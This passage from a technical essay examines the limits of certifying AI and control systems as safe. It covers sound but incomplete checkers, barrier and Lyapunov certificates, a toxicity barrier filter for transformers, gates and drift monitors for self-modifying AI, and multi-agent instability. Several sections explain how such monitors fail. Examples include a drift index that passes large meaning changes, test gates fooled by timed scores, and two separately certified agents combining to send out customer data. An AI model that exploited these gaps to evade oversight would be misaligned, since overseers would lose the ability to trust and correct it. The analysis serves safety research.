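According to a related theorem in the paper, the parameter settings that make a neural network robustly safe have zero volume, so a randomly chosen setting would almost never be one of them. The proof treats the network's safety margin as a continuous function of its parameters. But if a network's margin exceeds the requirement, continuity means that all networks with sufficiently similar parameters also meet the requirement, and these fill a positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) were also reasonably, though not perfectly, safe, with a hazard probability below 1%.

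### Certificates that sometimes refuse

Suppose someone could compute a number $q(x)$ for every program $x$, with $q(x) \geq 0$ exactly when $x$ is safe. Comparing $q(x)$ with zero would then decide safety for all programs, which contradicts Rice's theorem. Therefore, no computable quantity can be both sound and complete for every program. The same limit applies to a thousand measurements combined by a fixed rule, because that procedure is also an algorithm.

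The contradiction disappears if $q(x) \geq 0$ implies that $x$ is safe but some safe programs also score below zero. Such a quantity is sound but incomplete, and software engineers already rely on checks that work this way. An operating system's eBPF verifier admits an extension to the system's core only if it can prove that the extension is safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its own safety, which is much easier to check than to find. Pérez-Acle's general condition for such a check to be good enough is that it must admit every program that someone is obliged to allow and no program that breaks the rules, but may admit or reject the other safe programs.

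A sound checker, one that never approves an unsafe program, will always refuse some safe programs. For any such checker, someone can write a program that searches for the checker's approval of that same program and does harm only if it finds it. Approving the program would make it harmful, so a sound checker never approves it. The program therefore never does harm, and it is safe but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the checker. Refusing a program like this is no loss, since nobody has a use for it.

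The number of useful systems that a sound check rejects depends on the check and on what it has to examine. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language. Sound methods determined whether a program ever performed a forbidden action in 98.2% of cases, with no errors. They determined whether a program kept a secret for only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. Cruder checks can reject a rapidly increasing share of safe systems as systems grow. A rule that approved only models containing no forbidden action at all accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but 47.3% of those with five.

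Similar variation appears in software built around language models. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate for how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. The certificate was sound throughout, but its central condition held for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs. A company that mostly handles long documents could therefore use it almost all the time, but one that answers short, possibly hostile questions usually could not.

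*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) concludes that, beyond some level of complexity, no fixed verifier can certify every case in which a system complied with its policy. A case is one input with its output and the policy, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The proof shows only that a verifier cannot prove a case to be both compliant and highly complex. This does not establish the conclusion, because the obstacle is proving the complexity, which a verifier need not do to certify compliance. For example, if the policy is that a car must stay below 50 kilometres an hour, a verifier can check compliance with one comparison, however complicated the sensor data.

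A more serious objection is that restricted, checkable systems may not be capable enough to be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues hold that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and must take the state of the world as its input, which would put it beyond existing verification methods. If such a machine can also perform a harmful operation, no algorithm can decide which inputs lead to harm. It is much easier to decide whether the machine is safe on *all* inputs. It is not, because some input will make it run a harmful program.

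A system that can run any program can still be certified against some harms. The certificate for the coding agent without network hardware holds whatever program the agent runs. But removing a piece of hardware cannot rule out harms such as a subtle flaw in the code the agent writes.

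## When does a Lyapunov or barrier function prove that a system stays safe?

A program may do harm at its next step, however long it has run safely. Control engineers face the same difficulty with drones and robot arms, which have no natural stopping point. They check a single step from every state in a safe region, rather than following one run indefinitely. If no step leads out of the region, a machine that starts inside it never leaves. This check requires equations that predict how the machine moves and a function that turns its state into one number.

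### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt. Its *dynamics* are the rule by which those numbers change. A *Lyapunov function* gives each state a value that falls along every path the system can take. For a system that moves in steps and should settle at state 0, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require a function $V$ with $V(0) = 0$ and, for every other state $x$,

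$$V(x) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad V(f(x)) < V(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the state that follows $x$. When a cup of coffee cools, for example, the gap between its temperature and the room's keeps shrinking, so the gap is a Lyapunov function. A system that has such a function is *stable*, which means that it stays near its target if it starts near it, and eventually settles there.

A *barrier function* $B$ marks a safe set by its sign. In Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, $B$ must be negative at every unsafe state. Wherever $B$ is zero or positive, its rate of change must also satisfy a condition whose simplest form is

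$$\frac{dB}{dt} \geq -\alpha B,$$

with $\alpha$ a positive constant. The value may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If $\alpha = 1$ and $B$ starts at 1, it is still at least $e^{-t}$ at time $t$, which is always positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

A system is stable if it settles where it should, and safe if it never enters an unsafe state along the way. A car that always comes to rest in its parking space is stable, but it may hit someone before it gets there. Safety doesn't require stability either, since a car that circles an empty car park forever never settles but hits no one. An ordinary Lyapunov function $V$ can prove both properties. Because $V$ never rises as the system runs, a system that starts in the set of states where $V$ is at most some value $c$ stays in that set, and it is safe if every unsafe state lies outside the set.

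Long and colleagues show that a function $V$ can prove that a system settles without proving that it stays safe. They let $V$ rise temporarily as long as a weighted average of its values over the next few steps is lower than its current value. Suppose $V$ goes from 1 to 1.4 and then to 0.3. With the weights 0.4 and 1.6, which they used for an inverted pendulum, the average is $(0.4 \times 1.4 + 1.6 \times 0.3)/2 = 0.52$, so the condition holds even though the system temporarily leaves the set where $V$ is at most 1. Averaging over three steps more than doubled the region from which they could prove that the pendulum settles upright. But the pendulum may leave this region before it settles, so the result no longer proves safety by itself.

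### A car in a crosswind

Let $x$ be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step the steering leaves a fraction $a$ of the error uncorrected, and the wind moves the car by $d$, at most half a metre either way:

$$x_{\text{next}} = a x + d, \qquad -0.5 \leq d \leq 0.5.$$

For $a = 0.5$, a car within 1 metre of the centre is at most $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 = 1$ metre away after the next step. It therefore never leaves the set $|x| \leq 1$, whatever the wind does, and $B = 1 - |x|$ serves as a barrier function. If $a$ rises to 0.9, the same calculation gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.5 = 1.4$ and the proof fails. In general, the car is certain to stay within $r$ metres if $ar + 0.5 \leq r$, which means

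$$r \geq \frac{0.5}{1-a}.$$

The smallest guaranteed set is $|x| \leq 1$ for $a = 0.5$ and $|x| \leq 5$ for $a = 0.9$. No such set exists for $a = 1$, because a steady wind eventually pushes the car past any fixed distance.

Suppose there is a kerb 2 metres from the centre. With $a = 0.5$, the margin is 1 metre. With $a = 0.9$, a steady wind takes a car from the centre to 0.5, 0.95, 1.36, 1.72 and then 2.05 metres, so it hits the kerb at the fifth step. The change in steering doesn't affect the formula $B = 1 - |x|$, which doesn't contain $a$. An engineer who monitored only $B$ would see positive values for the first two steps and might conclude that the certificate still held. A test of stability in still air wouldn't catch the change either, because without wind the car returns to the centre for both values of $a$.

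An error in the assumed wind also matters more when the steering is weak. If gusts actually reach 0.6 metres, the guaranteed distance grows from 1 to 1.2 metres for $a = 0.5$, but from 5 to 6 metres for $a = 0.9$. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) handle disturbances of this kind in more complicated machines. Given a bound on the disturbance, which someone still has to supply, they prove that $V$ falls under the worst permitted disturbance everywhere outside a small region around the target. The machine may never settle exactly on the target, but it ends up within a known distance of it.

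A barrier function can also correct an unverified controller. Suppose $a = 0.9$ and an AI system proposes a steering correction $u$ at each step, so that the next position is $0.9x + u + d$. The car stays within 1 metre if $|0.9x + u| \leq 0.5$. A filter can accept any proposal that meets this condition and replace any other with the nearest value that does. At $x = 0.2$ it would accept a proposal of 0.1. At $x = 1$ it would change a proposal of 0 to −0.4. Like the judge function of Melo and colleagues, the filter works whatever the AI system proposes. It also avoids a weakness of judging outputs one at a time, because each accepted step leaves the car in a position where another safe step is possible.

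The filter can do this only if the steering can correct far enough in each step. If the limit is 0.3 metres per step, the smallest set the filter can guarantee is $|x| \leq 2$, which reaches the kerb and leaves no margin.

### Finding and checking neural certificates

A suitable function is easy to guess for a system described by one number $x$, but not for a drone. Vertovec and colleagues note that an established method, sum-of-squares programming, generally requires both the dynamics and the function to be polynomial. Many researchers therefore train a neural network as the Lyapunov or barrier function, often together with the controller. They sample states and adjust the network wherever it violates one of the required conditions.

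A network can satisfy the conditions at every sampled state and violate them in between. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, therefore add a search for counterexamples. The search starts from random states, moves step by step towards larger violations, and adds what it finds to the training data. When they tested a cart that balances a pole without this stage, the simulated runs passed in every repetition of the experiment, but the Lyapunov function never passed a formal check. With the stage included, both passed every time. Simulated runs can therefore all pass when the intended proof is false, although the failed checks do not show that the controllers were unsafe, since a good controller can come with a faulty proof.

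The proof comes from *bound propagation*, which computes limits on a quantity over a whole region at once, because even a search that looks exhaustive may have missed a counterexample. In the car example with $a = 0.5$, suppose a program has to show that the distance $x$ always shrinks when it is between 3 and 6 metres. The next distance is at most $0.5x + 0.5$, which lies between 2 and 3.5. Subtracting this range from the range 3 to 6 gives a reduction between −0.5 and 4 metres. This is inconclusive because the calculation includes the case where the current distance is 3 and the next is 3.5, which cannot happen. If the program splits the range at 4.5, the reduction is at least 0.25 metres in the lower half and at least 1 metre in the upper half, so the claim holds for every distance between 3 and 6 metres.

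This method of splitting inconclusive regions is called *branch and bound*. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. For each one, their program proves the barrier condition, finds a violation, or splits the region along its longest edge and tries again. Regions where the condition only just holds need the most splitting. Their slowest benchmark took 2,147 seconds and used about three million regions.

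The regions shrink to a conclusive size sooner when the program tracks more carefully how quantities depend on each other. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which two mathematically equivalent ways of writing a condition produce different ranges. One gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5 and the other from −5 to 0. The condition requires a value no greater than zero, so only the second form yields a proof.

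The proof does not depend on where the function came from, so a language model can propose it, as in *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a point in the plane starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed a control rule and the barrier function $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Automated solvers confirmed that the rule respected the control limits, that the starting points lay inside the circle, and that the forbidden disc lay outside it.

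The remaining condition was that the barrier function rises everywhere on the circle, so that the point turns back. The solver ran out of time on this condition, which involved a cosine. The language model then wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. Its third attempt succeeded, showing that the function rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. Across the benchmark, the method verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems. The model's mistakes are acceptable here because wrong proposals fail the check.

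### The largest verified systems

The results below are among the largest from 2025 and 2026. A planar drone moves only in a vertical plane. The times for Wei and colleagues are for the slowest of three checks, the check that $V$ falls.

| System | State variables | What the check proved | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | 4 | Every path from the set reaches a small region around the target | 21 hours | Li and colleagues |
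| Planar drone | 6 | No path leaves the set | 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Planar drone | 6 | $V$ falls despite disturbances, outside a small region | 8 minutes | Wei and colleagues |
| Robot arm | 8 | $V$ falls despite disturbances, outside a small region | 9.5 hours | Wei and colleagues |
| Drone in three dimensions | 10 | Paths draw closer together while they remain in the region | 11 minutes, including training | Harapanahalli and colleagues |

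The two planar drones have different controllers and certified regions, so the drop from 58 hours to 8 minutes is only a rough sign of progress. Within Wei and colleagues' results, the check took about 68 times as long with eight state variables as with six.

The ten-variable result is the largest, but it does not prove safety. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove *contraction*, which means that paths approach each other as long as they, and the shortest route between them, stay inside the verified region. In their simulations, some paths left the region. The controller brought them back, which is encouraging but does not prove that it always will. They leave a guarantee that the drone stays in the region to future work.

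Li and colleagues also trained a controller for a drone with twelve state variables. They simulated more than a million paths, and every one converged. But longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so they had no proof. They say formal verification remains challenging in higher dimensions. For systems with six variables, they could verify only that paths do not leave a set. Long and colleagues note that they have not applied their method to high-dimensional systems such as humanoid robots.

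The main reason is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving the range of every variable turns one region into four with two variables and into 1,024 with ten. Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid much of the splitting, but their method still requires $2^n$ checks for $n$ variables, which means 1,024 for their ten-variable drone and more than $10^{15}$ for a system with fifty variables. Better methods may well make proofs possible for considerably larger systems, as they did between 2025 and 2026, but a language model has thousands of internal numbers for every piece of text it processes.

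Published benchmarks may also make the field look more advanced than it is. Cao and colleagues collected 80 distinct systems from earlier work and found that only seven had five or more state variables. They argue that researchers chose test systems to suit their solvers.

### A barrier for toxic text

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, apply these methods to a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer turns each piece of text, or token, into a list of numbers and adjusts these lists in one layer after another. Singh and colleagues treat the layers as time, so that each token becomes a point moving smoothly over a curved surface. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score $h_0$. With $\gamma$ as the highest acceptable score, they define

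$$h = \gamma - h_0,$$

so the safe set is where $h$ is zero or more, and $h$ is the margin.

Their filter pushes the first token. The last token responds only through the influence that tokens have on one another, so a push first affects how fast $h$ is changing and only later $h$ itself, just as a car's pedal changes its speed before its position. The filter must therefore act before $h$ gets too low. An earlier barrier filter for the same model kept $h$ from falling below zero but let it get arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error could make the text toxic.

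To prevent this, Singh and colleagues enforce a minimum clearance $\varepsilon$ using a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows without limit as $h$ falls towards $\varepsilon$. One version is

$$V(h) = \log\frac{h}{h - \varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value they use in their simulation, $V$ is 0.41 at $h = 0.3$, 1.10 at $h = 0.15$ and 4.62 at $h = 0.101$. They also choose a target clearance $h_c$ above $\varepsilon$ and require

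$$\frac{dV}{dt} \leq -\beta\,\bigl(V(h) - V(h_c)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ sets the speed of recovery. Below the target, $V$ has to fall, so $h$ has to rise. Above the target, $h$ may decrease, but only at a limited rate. It follows that

$$h(t) \geq \min\bigl(h(0), h_c\bigr).$$

In the simulation, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $h_c$ is 0.3. If a run starts with a clearance $h$ of 0.45, the theorem guarantees that $h$ stays at or above 0.3, so the toxicity score never exceeds 0.2. If it starts at 0.15, $h$ never falls below 0.15 and the score never exceeds 0.35.

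The guarantee requires the starting clearance to be above $\varepsilon$ and its initial rate of change to be high enough. With the simulation's settings, a run that starts with a clearance of 0.15 must already be gaining at least 0.10 per unit of time. Developers could check both conditions before generating any text, but the method offers no guarantee for prompts that fail the check.

The theorem also allows for errors in the push itself. Let $\delta$ be the largest such error and $L$ the greatest effect that a push of size 1 can have on the quantity the filter controls. If engineers know both, they can tighten the filter's requirement by $L\delta$ and keep the full guarantee. Otherwise, the clearance stays above $\varepsilon$ as long as $\delta$ is within the *disturbance budget*, which for the filter in the simulation is

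$$\delta^* = \frac{\bar w}{L},$$

where $\bar w$ is the fastest rise in $h$ that the condition ever demands. The simulation's settings make $\bar w$ about 0.117. For a run that starts with enough clearance, an error of half the budget lowers the guaranteed clearance from 0.3 to about 0.27, and an error equal to the whole budget lowers it to about 0.19. The budget covers only errors in the push. Singh and colleagues sketch how to handle errors in the model of the transformer, but they don't claim a theorem.

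The simulation has only two tokens, each a point on a circle, and the "toxicity" of the last token depends only on its angle from a chosen safe direction. The score is below the threshold when this angle is less than 60 degrees, and the required clearance lowers that limit to about 53 degrees. In 150 trials without disturbances, the median of the lowest clearance was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the earlier one. Neither filter let the score cross the threshold.

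However, 1.3% of the trials with the new filter fell below the clearance of 0.1 that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues find it plausible that this happened because the theorem assumes the filter acts continuously, while the simulation updates it in steps, but they have not confirmed this by using smaller steps. The new filter also pushed about 56 times as hard as the earlier one. When an adversary disturbed the pushes by up to 0.1, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of trials, compared with 55% for the earlier filter. Raising the limit to 0.2 removed most of this advantage, with crossings in 65% of trials for the new filter and 78% for the earlier one.

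Singh and colleagues say their guarantees concern the mathematical model and the score $h_0$, "not … the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The mathematical model leaves out the separate layers, rounded numbers and partly random word choice of real language models. The proof also assumes that the filter can apply as much force as it needs. The force needed grows without limit as its effect on the score shrinks towards zero, so the guarantee lasts only while the tokens stay in a region where the force is effective. They leave even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to future work.

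The method also requires a smooth score, and many practical classifiers are not smooth. Engineers could use a smooth substitute that differs from the real classifier by at most $\eta$ everywhere. A clearance of $\tilde\varepsilon$ under the substitute then guarantees a clearance of at least $\tilde\varepsilon - \eta$ under the real classifier. The same subtraction would give a guarantee about toxicity itself if someone could bound the classifier's error on every possible text, but nobody has such a bound. Steering text towards low scores may also produce toxic text that the classifier wrongly scores as low.

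### Known dynamics and a definition of harm

For a machine with known equations, a barrier function does better than any benchmark on several of the six conditions. It is sound because meeting its own conditions provably implies safety. It is also uniform within its region, since it covers every state there and every disturbance up to the stated size.

Training a system to satisfy a verified certificate can't produce a false pass. Developers may not tune their systems to AILuminate, but Harapanahalli and colleagues train their controller on the certificate itself. Their training program computes a guaranteed limit on the worst violation in the region, and when the penalty for violations reaches zero, the property is proved. The training can still produce a controller that relies on errors in the equations, for example by making manoeuvres that work only if the motors respond instantly. The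 bound on disturbances has to be large enough to cover such errors.

Whether the guarantee persists when the system changes depends on someone noticing the change. In the car example, an engineer who measures the new $a$ can immediately update the guaranteed distance using $0.5/(1-a)$. With a neural controller, the engineer has to repeat the verification, which took more than nine hours for the robot arm. Retraining the controller, adding a heavier tool or connecting the machine to another one changes the dynamics and requires a new check. For now, measurability is a firmer limit than persistence because the checks can handle only a few state variables.

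Open-ended AI systems lack two things the proof starts from. The first is a model of the dynamics. The state of a coding agent's world includes the files it can change, the services that depend on them, and the people who will read or run its code. No known equation gives the next state from the present one, so nobody can check the next step from every state. A bound on the disturbance would not help much, because it would have to cover anything a user might ask for.

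A formal definition of harm is also missing. A collision can be defined as a set of positions, and a deleted database is easy to define too, but nobody has a comparable definition of a subtle flaw in a program or of misleading advice. If the unsafe set leaves these harms out, the proof does not cover them.

The method can still protect the physical part of a larger system. Suppose a language model plans the movements of a care robot and a barrier filter checks each command to the arm. With good equations for the arm and reliable sensors, the filter could guarantee that the arm never moves too fast near a patient, whatever the language model plans. But the filter limits only how the arm moves, so it would not stop the robot from handing the patient the wrong medicine.

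## Does a certificate hold when systems modify themselves or act together?

An engineer who fits a heavier tool to a robot arm knows that the old safety proof no longer applies. Some AI systems modify themselves without an engineer, by rewriting their code, revising their instructions or training on their own outputs, and any of these changes can alter the certified behaviour. Many also work alongside other AI systems, but a certificate for one system does not cover the others.

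### The next version

The dynamic half of Gumbau Mezquita's paper is about whether a certificate for a system's current version can establish whether the next version is safe. It represents self-modification as an update rule $\Phi$, an algorithm that takes any program $x$ and returns its next version $\Phi(x)$. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update changes its safety status.

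The theorem has three conditions. The next version's behaviour must depend only on the current version's behaviour, not on how its code is written. The update must make at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never answers anything must count as unsafe both before and after the update. Staying safe or staying unsafe under the update is then a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

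Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update removes every answer except the one to input 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, and predicting this takes no computation.

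The conclusion does hold for other update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers request 0 harmlessly, and each update makes it answer request $n$ the way it previously answered request $n+1$. A program could answer request 0 harmlessly but respond to request 1 by running another program $T$ and giving a harmless answer only once $T$ stops. The current version is safe, but the next is safe exactly when $T$ stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every $T$.

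Gumbau Mezquita also argues that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and which are therefore no longer general. This is too strong. Suppose an agent can rewrite anything except a filter on a separate machine that blocks every command that would delete a database. A proof that the agent never deletes a database will remain valid however long its behaviour keeps changing. Updates of this kind never make a safe system unsafe, so the theorem does not apply to them. The paper lists restricted updates as a way around the theorem, though they take away some of the system's capacity for self-improvement.

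### Proofs and tests before each change

Another option is to require a proof of safety before each change and to keep the new version switched off until someone has checked the proof, since otherwise the system would run uncertified during the check. This delays changes and rules out safe ones whose proofs are too long to find or check.

Gumbau Mezquita argues against having a second AI system approve the changes, because a supervisor must be as general as the system it judges, and so nobody can certify the supervisor either. But this argument depends on the supervisor also modifying itself, which its designers could prevent. It also depends on the supervisor having to work out the system's behaviour unaided. In proof-carrying code, by contrast, a small fixed program checks proofs that it could never have found itself.

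*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes the drawback of requiring proof clearer. It studies gates, algorithms that must approve or reject each proposed update, and proves that no gate can approve every real improvement and reject everything else. As in Pérez-Acle's proof, the counterexample is an update that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. Randomizing the gate does not help. Hiding its code may stop an attacker from finding such an update, but the update still exists.

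A gate that requires a proof of improvement can still be sound. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new program is better requires proving that the old one fails, but some programs fail only by running forever, and no proof system can prove this in every case. This fault is tolerable for safety because rejecting an update leaves the certified version in place.

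In practice, developers usually test updates rather than prove anything about them. A gate that tries a fixed number of candidates on fixed tasks, with a time limit, can identify every improvement in the timed score without error. However, the timed score can rise while real performance falls. Suppose the first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update then makes the system fast enough on one more task but breaks another. After five updates, the timed score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, even though the gate measured every timed score correctly and nobody tried to game the test. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would expose this loss.

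*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence of improvement and limits the risk of error over the whole series of updates. This is more practical for systems that learn from noisy data, but the evidence concerns only the chosen score. All five updates in the example would deserve approval under this rule, because each one really raises the timed score.

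### SAHOO and the Goal Drift Index

Developers can also monitor how far a system has moved from its original behaviour. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, define a Goal Drift Index that compares a model's current answers with its first ones:

$$GDI = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}$$

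Semantic drift is the change in an answer's meaning. Software estimates it by converting each answer into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between the two lists. Distributional drift is the distance between the original collection of answers and recent ones. Structural drift covers changes in features such as length and the use of code blocks, and lexical drift covers changes in word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and the 0.44 threshold to human judgements of which answers had drifted, using 54 observations from 18 calibration tasks with three cycles each.

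They tested the system on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, using 189 tasks split equally between programming, truthfulness and school mathematics. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model answered, software evaluated the answer, and a new prompt asked for a better one. A run was supposed to stop early if quality levelled off, the drift index passed its threshold, or the answer broke every constraint. The paper describes no retraining, so "self-improvement" here means revising answers, a much milder change than rewriting code or weights.

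A second index, the Capability Alignment Ratio, measures how much quality the model gains per unit of drift. For cycle $c$ it is

$$CAR_c = \frac{Q_c - Q_0}{GDI_c},$$

where $Q_0$ is the quality of the first answer and $Q_c$ that of the current one. The last column below applies this formula to the reported averages.

| Domain | Quality, first to last | Mean drift index | Constraint violations | Reported ratio | Mean gain divided by mean drift |
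|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.671 | 0.38 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 | 0.599 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.35 |

The truthfulness results are the most useful for judging whether the drift index works as a certificate. The model broke its constraints 170 times, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence, even though mean drift stayed well below 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues found these violations because they also checked the constraints directly.

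The index is a weighted average, so an answer with the maximum semantic drift of 1 would still pass, with an index of 0.38, if the other three components stayed at 0. Real answers are unlikely to change in quite this way, but removing "not" from a warning can reverse its meaning while barely changing its length, layout or vocabulary.

The Capability Alignment Ratio cannot serve as a safety limit because it does not restrict drift. A gain of 0.03 with a drift of 0.05 gives a ratio of 0.6, but so does a gain of 0.30 with a drift of 0.50, which is over the drift threshold. The reported ratios also don't fit the formula. An average of many ratios can differ from the ratio of two averages, but not by enough to explain the figures for truthfulness. With the reported averages and spreads, a mean ratio of 0.599 would require a mean gain of at least 0.19, but the reported mean gain is 0.026.

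The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. The count of 173 out of 189 tasks supports the higher figure, while a caption stating that 72.5% did not converge supports the lower one. The paper reports no comparison run without the safeguards, so the experiment does not establish that they reduced drift.

### Measuring from a safe starting point

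Measuring how far a system has drifted from its starting point doesn't show that the starting point was safe. If a model invents a source in three answers out of ten and keeps doing so in the same way, its drift is zero. Training it to stop would increase its drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model was misaligned, their index measures drift from misalignment.

Drift can support a certificate if someone knows two more things: the safety margin of the starting version, and how fast the margin can shrink as the system changes. Suppose the starting version has margin $m$, and a change of size 1 reduces the margin by at most $L$. Every version within a distance of

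$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

is then safe. If a robot's controller keeps it 2 metres from every obstacle, and a change of size 1 can move its path by at most 4 metres, any change smaller than 0.5 is safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, uses this rule as a gate for self-modification.

Scrivens contrasts the distance rule with gates that learn to tell safe changes from unsafe ones by their features. When the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, such a gate can avoid approving unsafe changes only by rejecting nearly everything. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve for each kind of change, with the centres one standard deviation apart, and the gate may approve only one in a million unsafe changes. The best possible gate would then approve only about 87 in a million safe changes. The distance rule avoids this trade-off because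 it approves only changes that are provably safe under its assumptions.

For language models, those assumptions are hard to establish. Scrivens tested the rule on GPT-2 by changing 147,456 adjustable numbers added to the model. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes inside the radius met this limit, and 8 of the 100 outside it failed. But Scrivens estimated $L$ from samples, with a safety factor of five, and did not prove it. The formula would have given a radius of about 97, but the experiment capped it at 2.53, so the 50 successes are weak evidence for the formula. Low perplexity also does not establish safety, because a model that predicts text well can still write harmful text.

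Staying within a fixed distance of one version also limits how much a system can improve. Improving it further requires measuring a new margin around a new version. Such repeated checks seem necessary in practice. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested language models before and after training on data they had generated themselves, and reported that safety declined gradually and cumulatively in every one.

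The checks can also go out of date. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, describes a saved verifier in a system called SEAR. Of the later trial runs that this verifier passed, 91% had failed. A developer who keeps the same verifier for every version of a system may be relying on a test that no longer works.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes a more careful routine, in which developers state a small set of safety properties in advance and software rechecks all of them at every release. In the paper's demonstration, the original properties held unchanged across six releases. The routine certifies each release separately and makes no prediction about the next one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that changes to the evaluators or the update procedure need stronger checks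 than isolated changes do, and that a different verifier is not necessarily independent.

### Agents that are safe only apart

Certificates can also fail when agents act together, even if no agent changes. Suppose one agent can read a customer database but has no network connection, and another has a network connection but no access to the database. An inspector can correctly certify that neither agent can send customer data over the internet on its own. But if the two share a folder, the first can copy the data into it and the second can send it.

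*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a harm requires two capabilities at once. A map that records only links from one single capability to another will miss the danger. The parts of a single agent can combine in the same way. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that software engineers have long studied faults that appear only when separately validated components interact, but research on AI agents has mostly examined one type of component at a time.

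Agents can also destabilise each other without combining any capabilities. Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, models several AI systems that keep adapting and influence one another. Let $W_k$ be a list of numbers that describes how far agent $k$ has moved from a validated state. It changes according to

$$\frac{dW_k}{dt} = -\alpha W_k + \gamma \sum_j A_{kj}(\Phi - W_j) + \text{noise}.$$

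The first term pulls the agent back towards its validated state at rate $\alpha$. The second term is the coupling, with strength $\gamma$. $\Phi$ is a shared target, such as a common training objective. $A_{kj}$ is agent $j$'s share of the influence on agent $k$, and the shares of influence on each agent add up to 1.

Two agents are enough to show the problem. With no noise, $\Phi = 0$, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, either agent alone returns to its validated state. If both have moved to +1, the coupling helps to pull them back. But if one is at +1 and the other at −1, each moves back at a rate of 0.10 while the coupling pushes it outwards at 0.15. Their deviations therefore keep growing, by 5% per unit of time.

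In a larger group, the danger comes from the pattern of deviations that the coupling reinforces most. For certain patterns, the weighted average of the other agents' deviations is a fixed multiple of each agent's own deviation. These multiples are the eigenvalues of the matrix $A$, and the most negative one, $\lambda_{\min}(A)$, determines the critical coupling:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\alpha}{|\lambda_{\min}(A)|}.$$

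Below $\gamma^*$ the group is stable, and above it the deviations grow without limit. In a complete network of five agents, where each is equally influenced by the other four, any pattern of deviations that sums to zero gives a multiple of −1/4. With $\alpha = 0.10$, the critical coupling is therefore 0.40. For two other networks of five agents, it is much lower:

| Network | $\lvert\lambda_{\min}(A)\rvert$ | Critical coupling $\gamma^*$ | Limit that the Lyapunov function proves |
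|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every agent influences every other | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ring: each agent has two neighbours | 0.809 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Star: all influence passes through one hub | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The last column comes from a joint Lyapunov function, half the sum of all the squared deviations. For the star, this function is sound but incomplete, because it cannot prove stability for couplings between 0.08 and 0.10.

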